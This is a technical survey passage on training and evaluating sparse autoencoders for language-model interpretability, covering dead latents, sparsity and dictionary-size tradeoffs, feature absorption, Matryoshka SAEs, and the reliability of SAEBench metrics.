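Under TopK, a latent that is never among the k largest activations doesn't affect the reconstruction, so its weights receive no gradient from the reconstruction error and it tends to stay unused. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died, which wasted compute and made the reconstruction substantially worse.

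They use two remedies. At the start of training, they point each latent's encoder direction the same way as its decoder direction. They also add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones have missed. For each token, the SAE computes its error e = x − x̂, takes the 512 dead latents with the largest encoder outputs, and builds from them an approximation ê of the error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖², with α = 1/32

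The extra term gives dead latents a gradient, and as they improve they can begin to rank among the top k. It adds about 10% to the compute. In the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, 7% of latents were dead at the end of training. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same weight of 1/32 and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs, which include those for MoE models. The JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B had few dead latents without any auxiliary loss. These figures are encouraging, but a latent counts as alive even if it activates only once in 10 million tokens.

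Other latents fire on a large share of tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000, or at most 78 latents. But 78 such latents would account for about 8 or more of the active latents on an average token. These high-frequency latents also tended to be harder to interpret, although less so in sparser SAEs.

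A latent can fire often without being faulty. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found the same frequent latents in SAEs trained in different ways. One is active on about 40% of tokens and fires more and more as a text goes on, while another is active on about 35% and fires more in the early part of a text. A latent that tracks position should fire often, because every token has a position.

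A large k produces a less useful kind of frequently active latent. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so an SAE with k = 512 can reconstruct it well by learning the few hundred directions along which activations vary most and using them on nearly every token, much as principal component analysis would. Gao and colleagues saw signs of such solutions from about k = 256. The reconstruction error is low, but the SAE loses the sparsity that might have separated one feature from another.

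### When sparser is worse

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that a small k damages an SAE's latents as well as reducing its accuracy. If k is below the number of features present on a token, the SAE can lower its error by mixing features together. Researchers generally accept that k can be too large, but they have been slower to worry about a small k because they assumed it only traded some accuracy for a shorter description.

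Their smallest example has two features at right angles, each of strength 1 when present. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of tokens, both features appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. The SAE may use one latent per token. If that latent points along feature 1, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses feature 2 in the second, for an average squared error of 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A latent tilted towards feature 2, in the direction (0.83, 0.55), matches neither feature but has a much lower average error. Its error is 0.308 when feature 1 is alone and 0.077 when both are present, so the average is 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154.

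Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs on artificial data whose features they knew. One dataset had five features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They started another SAE from the correct solution but gave it an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK permits because its budget is an average. Training moved it away from that solution. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each picked up a small amount of it, or a negative amount when the correlation was negative.

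A larger set had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a lower MSE (2.73) than an SAE with the 50 correct directions and the same L0 (4.88). Too low an L0 affected every latent, whereas many latents were still correct with an L0 of 18. SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

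The paper also proves that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some tokens have more than k active features. In the proof, which leaves out the SAE's bias terms, the error always favours positive mixing, even between features that coincide only by chance. In the trained SAEs, however, the mixing followed the sign of the correlation between features and disappeared when they were uncorrelated. The proof therefore supports the general claim that a low L0 favours wrong dictionaries, but only the experiments are evidence for negative mixing.

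Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for two indirect signs of it. One was the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions, which should rise when latents pick up the same features. In the toy models, this average was lowest at the true L0. The other was sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier that sees only a few latents can detect known concepts. For BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200. Below that, the decoder directions quickly became more similar. Most of the open SAEs they found on Neuronpedia, a public library of SAEs, have an L0 below 100.

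This evidence is weaker than the toy results. The experiments cover a few layers of two small dense models. At layer 5 of Gemma, the similarity curve is nearly flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure for ruling out values that are clearly too low, not for finding an exact optimum. At layer 12, the probing scores differ by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The best L0 depends on both the SAE and the language model. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave a toy SAE only 25 latents for 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6. A single L0 also may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs degraded less than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold. In the toy models, a JumpReLU recipe from Anthropic settled close to the true L0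 over a wide range of λ. This is an advantage over a fixed budget, which the user has to guess.

Earlier results from Gao and colleagues on GPT-2 small only partly support the argument. As k rose, individual latents became better at detecting known concepts, up to a point, and their effects on the model's output became more focused. But simple token patterns explained them less well. Someone who wants latents that are easy to label may still prefer a low k, at the risk that some labels describe mixtures of features. Mixed latents are a greater risk for anyone who edits a model's behaviour through its latents, because strengthening one strengthens several features at once.

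### Reading a curve of error against L0

Papers usually compare SAE methods by plotting error against L0, with one point per trained SAE and one curve per method. Readers can compare two curves at the same L0 to see which method has lower error, or at the same error to see which uses fewer active latents. The finding that Gated SAEs need half the L0 comes from comparing methods at equal error.

One result per method is not enough to compare two methods when the results are at different L0 values. Suppose method P has an FVU of 0.20 at an L0 of 80, and method Q has an FVU of 0.24 at an L0 of 40. At an L0 of 80, Q would be better than P if its FVU fell to 0.18, but worse if it fell only to 0.22. This problem is common with penalties, because the user cannot set L0 exactly. Bussmann and colleagues complain that earlier JumpReLU comparisons used SAEs with significantly different L0. Gao and colleagues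 dealt with the problem by interpolating between trained SAEs.

Comparing methods at equal L0 can still mislead if only one value is tested, because their ranking can change with L0. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU at an L0 of 16, but not at 32 or 64, even though its reconstruction error was lower at all three.

In the work on incorrect L0, the toy SAE with the correct features has the higher error curve when L0 is below its true value, so choosing the lower curve there selects the wrong dictionary. A lower curve shows that a method compresses activations better. Claiming that the method also finds better features requires other evidence, such as probing results, that L0 is high enough.

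Comparisons between dense and MoE models need whole curves for the same reason. If the two models activate different numbers of features per token, the same k could be nearly adequate for one and far too small for the other. *Qwen-Scope* offers two values of k at a single dictionary size for each dense model. For its MoE models, the dictionary is four times larger at the higher k, so users cannot separate the effects of sparsity and dictionary size.

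## Dictionary size: what more latents buy

With k fixed, enlarging the dictionary can still lower the reconstruction error, because the SAE has more latents to choose from on each token. Some of the extra latents represent features that a smaller dictionary missed. Others split features it already had, and some cause latents that used to work to stop firing on some of the tokens where they should. The error can fall in all of these cases, so a lower error does not show which of them occurred.

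### Error as a function of n and k

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's residual stream, each until its error had almost stopped falling, and fitted a single formula to the results. With their fitted values filled in, it is

L(n, k) = 0.61 · k^0.26 · n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 · k^(−0.085)

L is the FVU, and the term containing n is the error that more latents can remove. This term is a power law in n, with an exponent of about −0.16 at k = 32 and −0.22 at k = 128, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once. In any dictionary with more than about 490 latents, the term falls as k rises, because the k in the exponent of n outweighs the factor k^0.26.

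The term that doesn't depend on n is the irreducible error, which remains however wide the dictionary gets. It falls slowly as k grows, from 0.20 at k = 32 to 0.18 at k = 128.

An SAE with 131,072 latents and k = 32 has a removable error of 0.220 and an irreducible error of 0.199, for a total of 0.419. Doubling the number of latents multiplies the removable error by 2^(−0.163), or 0.893. This lowers the removable error to 0.196 and the total to 0.395, a reduction of about 6% in the total. Halving the removable error would take about 71 times as many latents.

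| | n = 131,072 | n = 262,144 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.419 | 0.395 |
| k = 128 | 0.336 | 0.313 |

Raising k reduces the error far more effectively than adding latents. Going from 32 to 128 active latents at the original width lowers the error to 0.336. To reach that error at k = 32, the SAE would need nearly 19 times as many latents, or about 2.4 million, if the formula holds that far. The formula fails when k approaches the dimension of the stream, because reconstruction then becomes trivial.

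Gao and colleagues warn that comparing errors across different n is not quite fair, since a wider dictionary passes more information. Each doubling of n adds about one bit per active latent to the choice of which latents are active, or about 32 bits per token at k = 32. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, which has no structure to learn, the error still fell as n grew, with an exponent of −0.04. The exponent was about −0.26 on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream also has 768 dimensions, so most of the gain on real activations seems to come from structure in the data.

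The "irreducible" term describes the dictionary sizes that Gao and colleagues trained and may not be a true limit, because an unlimited dictionary could give every vector its own latent.

They also varied the language model, using smaller relatives of GPT-4 with the same architecture and training setup. With k held at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as n grew. The natural explanation is that larger models have more features, but they may also have more features active on each token, in which case k = 32 would fit them worse. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether an MoE model needs more latents than a dense one, because all the models shared an architecture.

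### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Two projects from 2024 scaled SAEs to millions of latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used ReLU with an L1 penalty to train three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Each SAE averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token, and its reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. OpenAI used TopK for its largest GPT-4 SAE, which it trained on a layer five-sixths of the way through the model.

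| SAE | Latents | Dead | Live latents, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, "1M" | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, "4M" | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, "34M" | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Both teams used the 10-million-token test for dead latents. By that test, going from 4 to 34 million latents on Sonnet made the dictionary eight times as large but increased the number of live latents by a factor of only a little over four. The GPT-4 SAE has half as many latents as the largest Sonnet one but more live ones, more because of the auxiliary loss and the initialisation than because of differences between the two language models. Gao and colleagues did not have the compute to train the GPT-4 SAE to convergence. In their text, they report only the damage to GPT-4's predictions, not the SAE's k or explained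 variance.

Anthropic withheld Sonnet's size, and neither paper says whether its model is dense or MoE, so nobody outside the two companies can use these dictionaries as evidence about either architecture.

Live latents can also duplicate one another. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) applied the MoE design to the autoencoder itself, using a router to send each activation vector to one of several small SAEs. On GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents in total, these Switch SAEs reconstructed activations somewhat worse than an ordinary TopK SAE of the same width, probably because a feature found in all kinds of text needs a copy in every small SAE. Between 5 and 10% of the Switch SAEs' latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent, while the TopK SAE had essentially no such latents.

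### Which concepts get a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. To search for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether the explanation was specific to the concept.

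Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. When they rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided across the SAEs. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance.

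A simple model explains why frequency should matter so much. In a warm-up case, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, assume that every feature is either present at strength 1 or absent, and that features don't interfere. A feature without a latent costs 1 in squared error each time it appears. A feature with one costs only the sparsity penalty λ. If feature i appears on a share p_i of tokens, giving it a latent saves

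p_i (1 − λ)

per token on average. The best use of n latents is then to cover the n most frequent features. If p_i falls as a power of the feature's rank, the error falls as a power of n, which is the kind of curve that the experiments show.

The rule has three limitations. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's, so a rare concept could lack a latent either because the SAE seldom saw it or because Sonnet never learned a distinct feature for it. The search for each name also counted false matches, such as the verb "lead" for the element. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York state would together pick out New York City.

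Rare concepts also need more training data. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the number of training tokens has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, where the tokens needed for convergence rose roughly as n^0.65 for n latents. They add that this can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero.

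### Splitting, absorption and hedging

A wider dictionary adds rarer concepts, but it also changes what the existing latents mean, so choosing its size is not only a matter of budget.

In feature splitting, several specific latents in a larger SAE take the place of one latent in a smaller SAE. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in their 1M dictionary, two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary, all pointing in similar directions. Splitting doesn't necessarily lose anything, since the eleven together may fire wherever the original did. But someone looking for a single San Francisco latent won't find one in the larger dictionaries, and has to decide which of the three dictionaries has the right number of San Francisco latents.

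In feature absorption, a general latent still exists but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific latent represents the general feature there instead. David Chanin and colleagues described the effect in 2024. The pressure for sparsity causes it.

Let c be the direction for "city" and p the direction for "Paris", both of length 1 and at right angles. A token for Paris has the vector c + p, because Paris is also a city, and a token for any other city has the vector c. Suppose 10% of city tokens are Paris. A faithful SAE has one latent along c and one along p. It reconstructs every token exactly, with two active latents on Paris and one on other cities, for an average of 1.1 active latents per token.

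Another SAE keeps the city latent but points its second latent along c + p. The second latent can reconstruct the Paris vector alone, so the city latent stays off on Paris. The encoder can do this by using the direction c − p for the city latent, which gives it a value of 1 on other cities and 0 on Paris. This SAE also reconstructs everything exactly, but it uses only one active latent on every token. Paris tokens need one fewer active latent because the specific latent now includes the general feature. An L1 penalty favours the same solution, since the activations on Paris sum to 1.41 instead of 2. Under TopK, another feature can use the freed slot.

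The strongest examples of the resulting "city" latent would all be cities, so anyone who labels it from them will call it a city detector and may never notice that it misses Paris. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, and each could create another such gap.

Feature hedging comes from having too few latents. If the SAE in the example has only one latent, it can't represent both features. Pointing the latent exactly along c gives no error on other cities and an error of 1 on Paris, for an average error of 0.100. Tilting it about 6 degrees towards p lowers the average to 0.089, but the latent then represents the city feature with a little of the Paris feature mixed in.

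The previous section described the same kind of mixing when k is too small. Here n is too small, so allowing more active latents wouldn't help. Adding a Paris latent would remove the cause of the hedging, but it would also create the conditions for absorption. Widening a dictionary to reduce hedging can therefore lead to absorption.

### Would a wide enough dictionary find the true features?

Researchers once hoped that, past a certain size n, the dictionary would contain all of the model's true features, so increasing n further would add nothing. This argument depends on four premises.

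1. Each activation vector is a sum of a few fixed directions, drawn from a finite list of features.
2. The training objective is lowest when each latent stands for exactly one feature on that list.
3. Training gets close to this minimum.
4. A wider dictionary keeps the features that a narrower one found and adds others.

If all four premises hold, the latents should stop changing once the dictionary has room for the whole list. The evidence is mixed. The larger Sonnet dictionaries do contain concepts that the small one lacked. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in the 4M and 34M SAEs with no counterpart among the nearest latents in the 1M SAE. But the San Francisco latent split twice as the dictionary grew, rather than staying intact. The absorption example also contradicts the premise about the objective, since the SAE with a gap in its city latent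 scores better than the faithful one. And a dictionary in which 65% of the latents are dead is plainly some way from the best use of its size.

This argument implies that there is a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into others). To test this, researchers have moved latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one. Some of these latents improve the narrow SAE's reconstruction, so they carry information that it lacked. Others can only replace similar latents already there. Researchers have also trained a smaller SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE, treating each direction as an activation vector, and found that many latents are combinations. For example, an "Einstein" latent breaks down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

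The transplants do little to weaken the argument, which doesn't depend on a narrow SAE being complete. The decomposition is a stronger objection. If widening a dictionary brought its latents closer to atomic features, latents in wide SAEs should be the hardest to break down, but many of them look like compounds of more general concepts. However, the language model may still use a decoder direction as a single unit even if it lies close to a sum of others. Somebody also had to choose the second SAE's size, so there is no more reason to consider its latents atomic than those of the first.

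Wide dictionaries are still useful, but choosing a width is more like choosing the scale of a map than finishing a search. Someone tracing how a model handles one landmark may need the eleven San Francisco latents, while a single latent is better for measuring how often the model mentions the city. Templeton and colleagues are unsure that "all the features" is the right way to think about the problem. If it is, they suspect that they are orders of magnitude short, and that finding every feature at every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the language model did.

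### When a feature is a surface

The premise about fixed directions may also be false, because some features seem to need more than one dimension. For instance, a model could place the days of the week around a circle, so that no single direction represents "day". Michaud and colleagues call such features manifolds and ask how they affect a dictionary as it grows.

Suppose the points of a feature lie on a circle of radius 1, and only one latent may be active at a time. Four evenly spaced latents leave an average squared error of 0.18, eight leave 0.05, and 24 leave 0.006. As latents are added, each covers a narrower arc and the error falls a little more. Michaud and colleagues saw this tiling when they trained ReLU SAEs on a circle, and the loss kept improving as the number of latents grew into the dozens. A dictionary could therefore use a large share of its latents on smaller and smaller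 parts of one common feature, leaving none for rare features.

Their model turns this into a problem of allocation. Feature i appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+a), and n_i latents reduce the loss on it to n_i^−b. A large a means that frequency drops quickly from common to rare features, and a small b means that tiling goes on paying for a long time. The SAE minimises

Σ p_i n_i^(−b), with Σ n_i = n

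At the minimum, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, which makes n_i proportional to p_i^(1/(1+b)). If b is larger than a, the number of features found grows in proportion to n. If b is smaller than a, the common features take nearly fixed shares of the dictionary however large it becomes, and the number of features found grows only as

n^((1+b)/(1+a))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. Even one manifold can greatly reduce the number of features found. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

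As Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, it is unknown whether this happens in language models. Their estimate of b comes from artificial data. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point is the same distance from the centre, b was about 0.05 and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the distance varied, as it would if the feature could be strong or weak, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. That is enough for one latent in each direction along every axis, and combinations of these can reconstruct any point at any strength. Michaud and colleagues consider the varying case more realistic and say it is probably the strongest argument that real SAEs avoid the problem.

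Their evidence about the value of a is harder to use. They ranked the latents of some Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire, measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred that a is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their own formula is −(1 + a), so the value of a would be negative, which would put the SAEs in the harmless range. They also caution that absorption and tiling can make the frequencies of latents differ from those of features.

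A more direct check is to look for the tiles, since neighbouring tiles on a low-dimensional surface should have nearly identical decoder directions. In the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such a neighbour. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined one of them and found that all of those neighbours were dead, so they couldn't have covered part of a surface. An SAE trained on the image model Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, though these may be duplicates. Heavy tiling therefore remains possible in language models, but nobody has yet observed it.

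### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, are an attempt to widen a dictionary without damaging its general latents. They take their name from Russian nesting dolls. The designer picks a series of sizes n₁ < n₂ < … < n and requires the first n₁ latents to reconstruct the activations without help, then the first n₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary:

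loss = Σ_j ‖x − x̂_j‖²

Here x̂_j is the reconstruction from the first n_j latents only. A limit or penalty on active latents applies as in any other SAE.

In the Paris example, take nested sizes of 1 and 2. With the faithful latents c and p, the inner dictionary has only the city latent. It reconstructs other cities exactly and makes an error of 1 on Paris, for an average of 0.1, while the full dictionary makes no error. With the absorbed latents, the inner dictionary outputs zero on Paris, because the city latent is off there and the Paris latent is only in the full dictionary. This gives an error of 2 on Paris and an average of 0.2. Absorption now adds reconstruction error, so the faithful solution has the lower loss unless the penalty λ per active latent is greater than 1.

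This arrangement has two drawbacks. Paris again takes two active latents, so at a fixed k fewer are left for everything else on that token. The inner dictionary is also a narrow SAE, so its loss favours hedging. In the example, the combined loss is lowest when the city latent tilts about 3 degrees towards Paris, half as much as it would with no second latent. The full dictionary then makes an error of about 0.003 on every city except Paris, where an ordinary SAE with two latents would make none.

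The published results on Gemma 2 2B agree in direction with the arithmetic. Matryoshka SAEs showed less absorption than ordinary SAEs and detected known concepts better, but their reconstructions were slightly worse. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for someone who wants a "city" latent that fires on all cities.

Nesting only partly answers the doubts about true features. Its objective lets general and specific latents coexist, so a wide dictionary no longer has to give up coarse latents to gain fine ones. But the designer chooses the nested sizes, and different sizes could sort the latents differently. The innermost group also holds whichever latents reduce the error most, which favours frequent and strong features. Those will often be general concepts, but they could just as easily include a frequent formatting token.

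## Interpretability as something separate from reconstruction

The loss that trains an SAE contains reconstruction error and sometimes a sparsity penalty, but nothing about meaning. Researchers therefore have to measure interpretability separately. They use the word for three different claims about a latent:

- **Description:** a person or a language model can state when the latent fires.
- **Concept detection:** the latent fires on a concept that the researcher chose in advance, such as French text, and on little else.
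- **Control:** changing the latent's activation changes the model's output as the description would suggest.

A latent can meet one of these standards and fail the others. A latent that fires on the comma in a date is easy to describe but matches no concept on a typical researcher's list. Another might detect French text perfectly but not affect the language of the model's answer, because later layers use other directions to determine it.

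### Testing a description

The usual test of a description is detection scoring, in which one language model writes the description and another tries to use it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, apply it to 1,000 live latents per SAE, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For each latent, the steps are:

1. Run the SAE over 2 million tokens of text, in sequences of 128 tokens, and record where the latent fires.
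2. Collect the sequences with the highest activations, add some weaker ones, and mark the tokens on which the latent fired.
3. Ask a language model, the explainer, to describe the pattern.
4. Build a test set of 14 sequences: two with the highest activations, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten random ones.
5. Give a second model, the scorer, the description and the unmarked test sequences in shuffled order, and ask which of them activate the latent.

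The score is the share of correct answers. Other studies report F1, which combines precision (the share of the scorer's picks that are right) with recall (the share of active sequences that the scorer picks).

Suppose a latent fires on text about inheritance law, and the explainer describes it as "formal writing". The test set has 10 sequences that activate the latent and 10 that don't. The scorer picks 12 sequences, 9 of which activate the latent, so precision is 9/12 = 0.75 and recall is 9/10 = 0.90.

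F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82

The scorer correctly classifies 9 of 10 active sequences and 7 of 10 silent ones, so its accuracy is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.82. Both scores look respectable, even though the description is far too broad. If the latent fires in 1% of ordinary texts, then 1,000 texts include 10 active ones. At the same error rates, the scorer finds 9 of those but also marks 297 silent texts as active, so its precision is 0.03 and its F1 is 0.06.

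The mix of sequences also determines the score a useless description would get. With equal numbers of active and silent sequences, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. In SAEBench's mix, a scorer that always answered "silent" would correctly label 10 of 14 sequences, an accuracy of 0.71, if the latent is silent on all the random ones. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured 0.84 for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, which is only 0.13 above the score from always answering "silent".

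Detection scoring is also unlikely to expose absorption. The active test sequences can't include one where the latent should have fired but stayed off throughout, and ten random sequences will rarely include one either.

### Testing concepts and control

Sparse probing tests how well latents detect concepts. The experimenter starts with two groups of labelled texts, such as biographies of nurses and of other professionals, and averages each latent's activation over the tokens of each text. The latent whose average differs most between the groups becomes the only input to a logistic regression classifier, which is scored by its accuracy on new texts. SAEBench has 35 such yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, with 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts per task. It also tests probes with two or five latents.

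The simplest test of control is steering. The experimenter adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction d to the model's activation h at some layer and reads what the model then writes:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the latent's direction and a negative one suppresses it.

RAVEL is a more demanding test of whether an edit can change one fact and leave related facts alone. The experimenter encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and replaces some of the latent values for Paris with those for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with French. The score is the average of two rates: how often the targeted attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same. SAEBench uses 7,000 training examples to choose which latents to copy, so the score depends on both the dictionary and this supervised search.

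### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, using seven training methods. The dictionaries have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranges from 20 to 1,000. The suite has eight metrics. Besides loss recovered, detection scoring, sparse probing and RAVEL, it measures absorption and includes three tests that suppress latents:

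- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on biased data, such as male professors and female nurses only. It then zeroes the latents most closely tied to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** zeroes the latents most closely tied to one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
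- **Unlearning** suppresses latents tied to dangerous biology and checks that unrelated knowledge survives.

| Metric | With more latents | With higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | better | better |
| Detection scoring | better | often worse |
| Sparse probing, one latent | little difference | sometimes best at moderate values |
| Absorption | worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs | better |
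| SCR | worse for most methods, better for Matryoshka SAEs | sometimes best at moderate values |
| TPP | worse | better, even above 400 |

RAVEL also favoured an L0 above 400. Unlearning depended heavily on the layer, with scores near zero at the latest layers tested.

Better reconstruction often came with worse scores on other metrics. Widening a dictionary improved its reconstructions and descriptions but increased absorption. Matryoshka SAEs had weaker reconstructions but led on five of the eight metrics, mostly at L0 values between 40 and 200. ReLU SAEs were the worst at preserving the model's predictions, yet those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best one-latent probing scores.

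Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wider dictionaries perform worse because of feature splitting. If a wide dictionary spreads one concept over many latents, zeroing 20 of them removes less of the concept. But the decline in SCR persisted when they zeroed more latents, so the number zeroed does not fully explain it. Every SAE also trained on the same 500 million tokens, which leaves a wide dictionary with less data per latent, so short training may account for some of the decline that appears to come from width.

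### How much noise the scores contain

SCR and TPP have since lost much of their credibility. Chanin audited six SAEBench tests by repeating each one on a fixed SAE, tracking the scores through training, and running the tests on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. RAVEL and detection scoring need real language, so Chanin could not validate them on the artificial data.

With 500 latents zeroed, SCR and TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. On the artificial data with 10 latents zeroed, TPP scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely the decoder directions matched the true features. An SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. One-latent probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.70 for concepts that the SAE could at least partly represent. The evidence that wide dictionaries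 isolate concepts badly now comes mainly from absorption, which the audit did not cover.

Chanin also calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is reliable. The threshold is 0.035 for SAEBench's original one-latent probing and 0.016 for detection scoring. A newer version of the probing test, with 113 datasets, lowers the probing threshold to 0.004. Similar SAEs are still hard to rank. When four Matryoshka designs were each trained from three random seeds, differences between the designs could be distinguished from noise on only seven of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction.

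### Known answers and random baselines

A stable score can still be high when an SAE has learned the wrong directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic 100-dimensional activations generated from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Each SAE had the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally frequent, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in language, every method explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other methods 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

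*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) ran a similar check on a small language model trained on children's stories. In each feed-forward layer, only 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active on a token, so the layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors. An SAE with 8,192 latents and k = 8 reconstructed that output with a normalised error of 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest decoder direction was 0.465. The model's neurons are highly interpretable, so their output vectors were a good set of directions for the SAE to find, and it mostly missed them.

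No such ground truth is available for real models of ordinary size. *Sanity Checks* therefore compares fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose training is restricted, and its most detailed comparison is at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 latents. A frozen-decoder SAE keeps random decoder directions and trains only its encoder. A frozen-encoder SAE keeps random encoder directions and learns its thresholds and decoder. A soft-frozen SAE starts from random decoder directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

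Reconstruction separates these variants clearly. At an L0 of 160, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen version 79%, and the two frozen versions 58% and 60%. The interpretability scores of BatchTopK SAEs were much closer together:

- **Detection scoring** gave 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.
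- **One-latent probing** at an L0 of 225 gave 0.70 for both the fully trained and the frozen-decoder SAE, and 0.65 with a frozen encoder.
- **RAVEL** gave 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained SAE, up to 0.78 for the soft-frozen one, and 0.57 to 0.62 with a frozen decoder.

The soft-frozen SAE, which provides the closest matches, is only loosely a random baseline because it can still learn a good deal. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. Training can raise that to about 0.6 while the direction keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder is also free to learn. The soft-frozen SAE's scores therefore don't show that random directions are enough.

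The probing results cast more doubt on the test than on SAEs. A probe uses only the encoder's output, so freezing the decoder may do little to lower its score. The frozen encoder scores 0.65, the same as Karvonen and colleagues report for probing the residual stream's own coordinates at this layer. The fully trained SAE scores 0.05 higher, which is not much more than the 0.035 needed for a reliable difference according to Chanin's audit.

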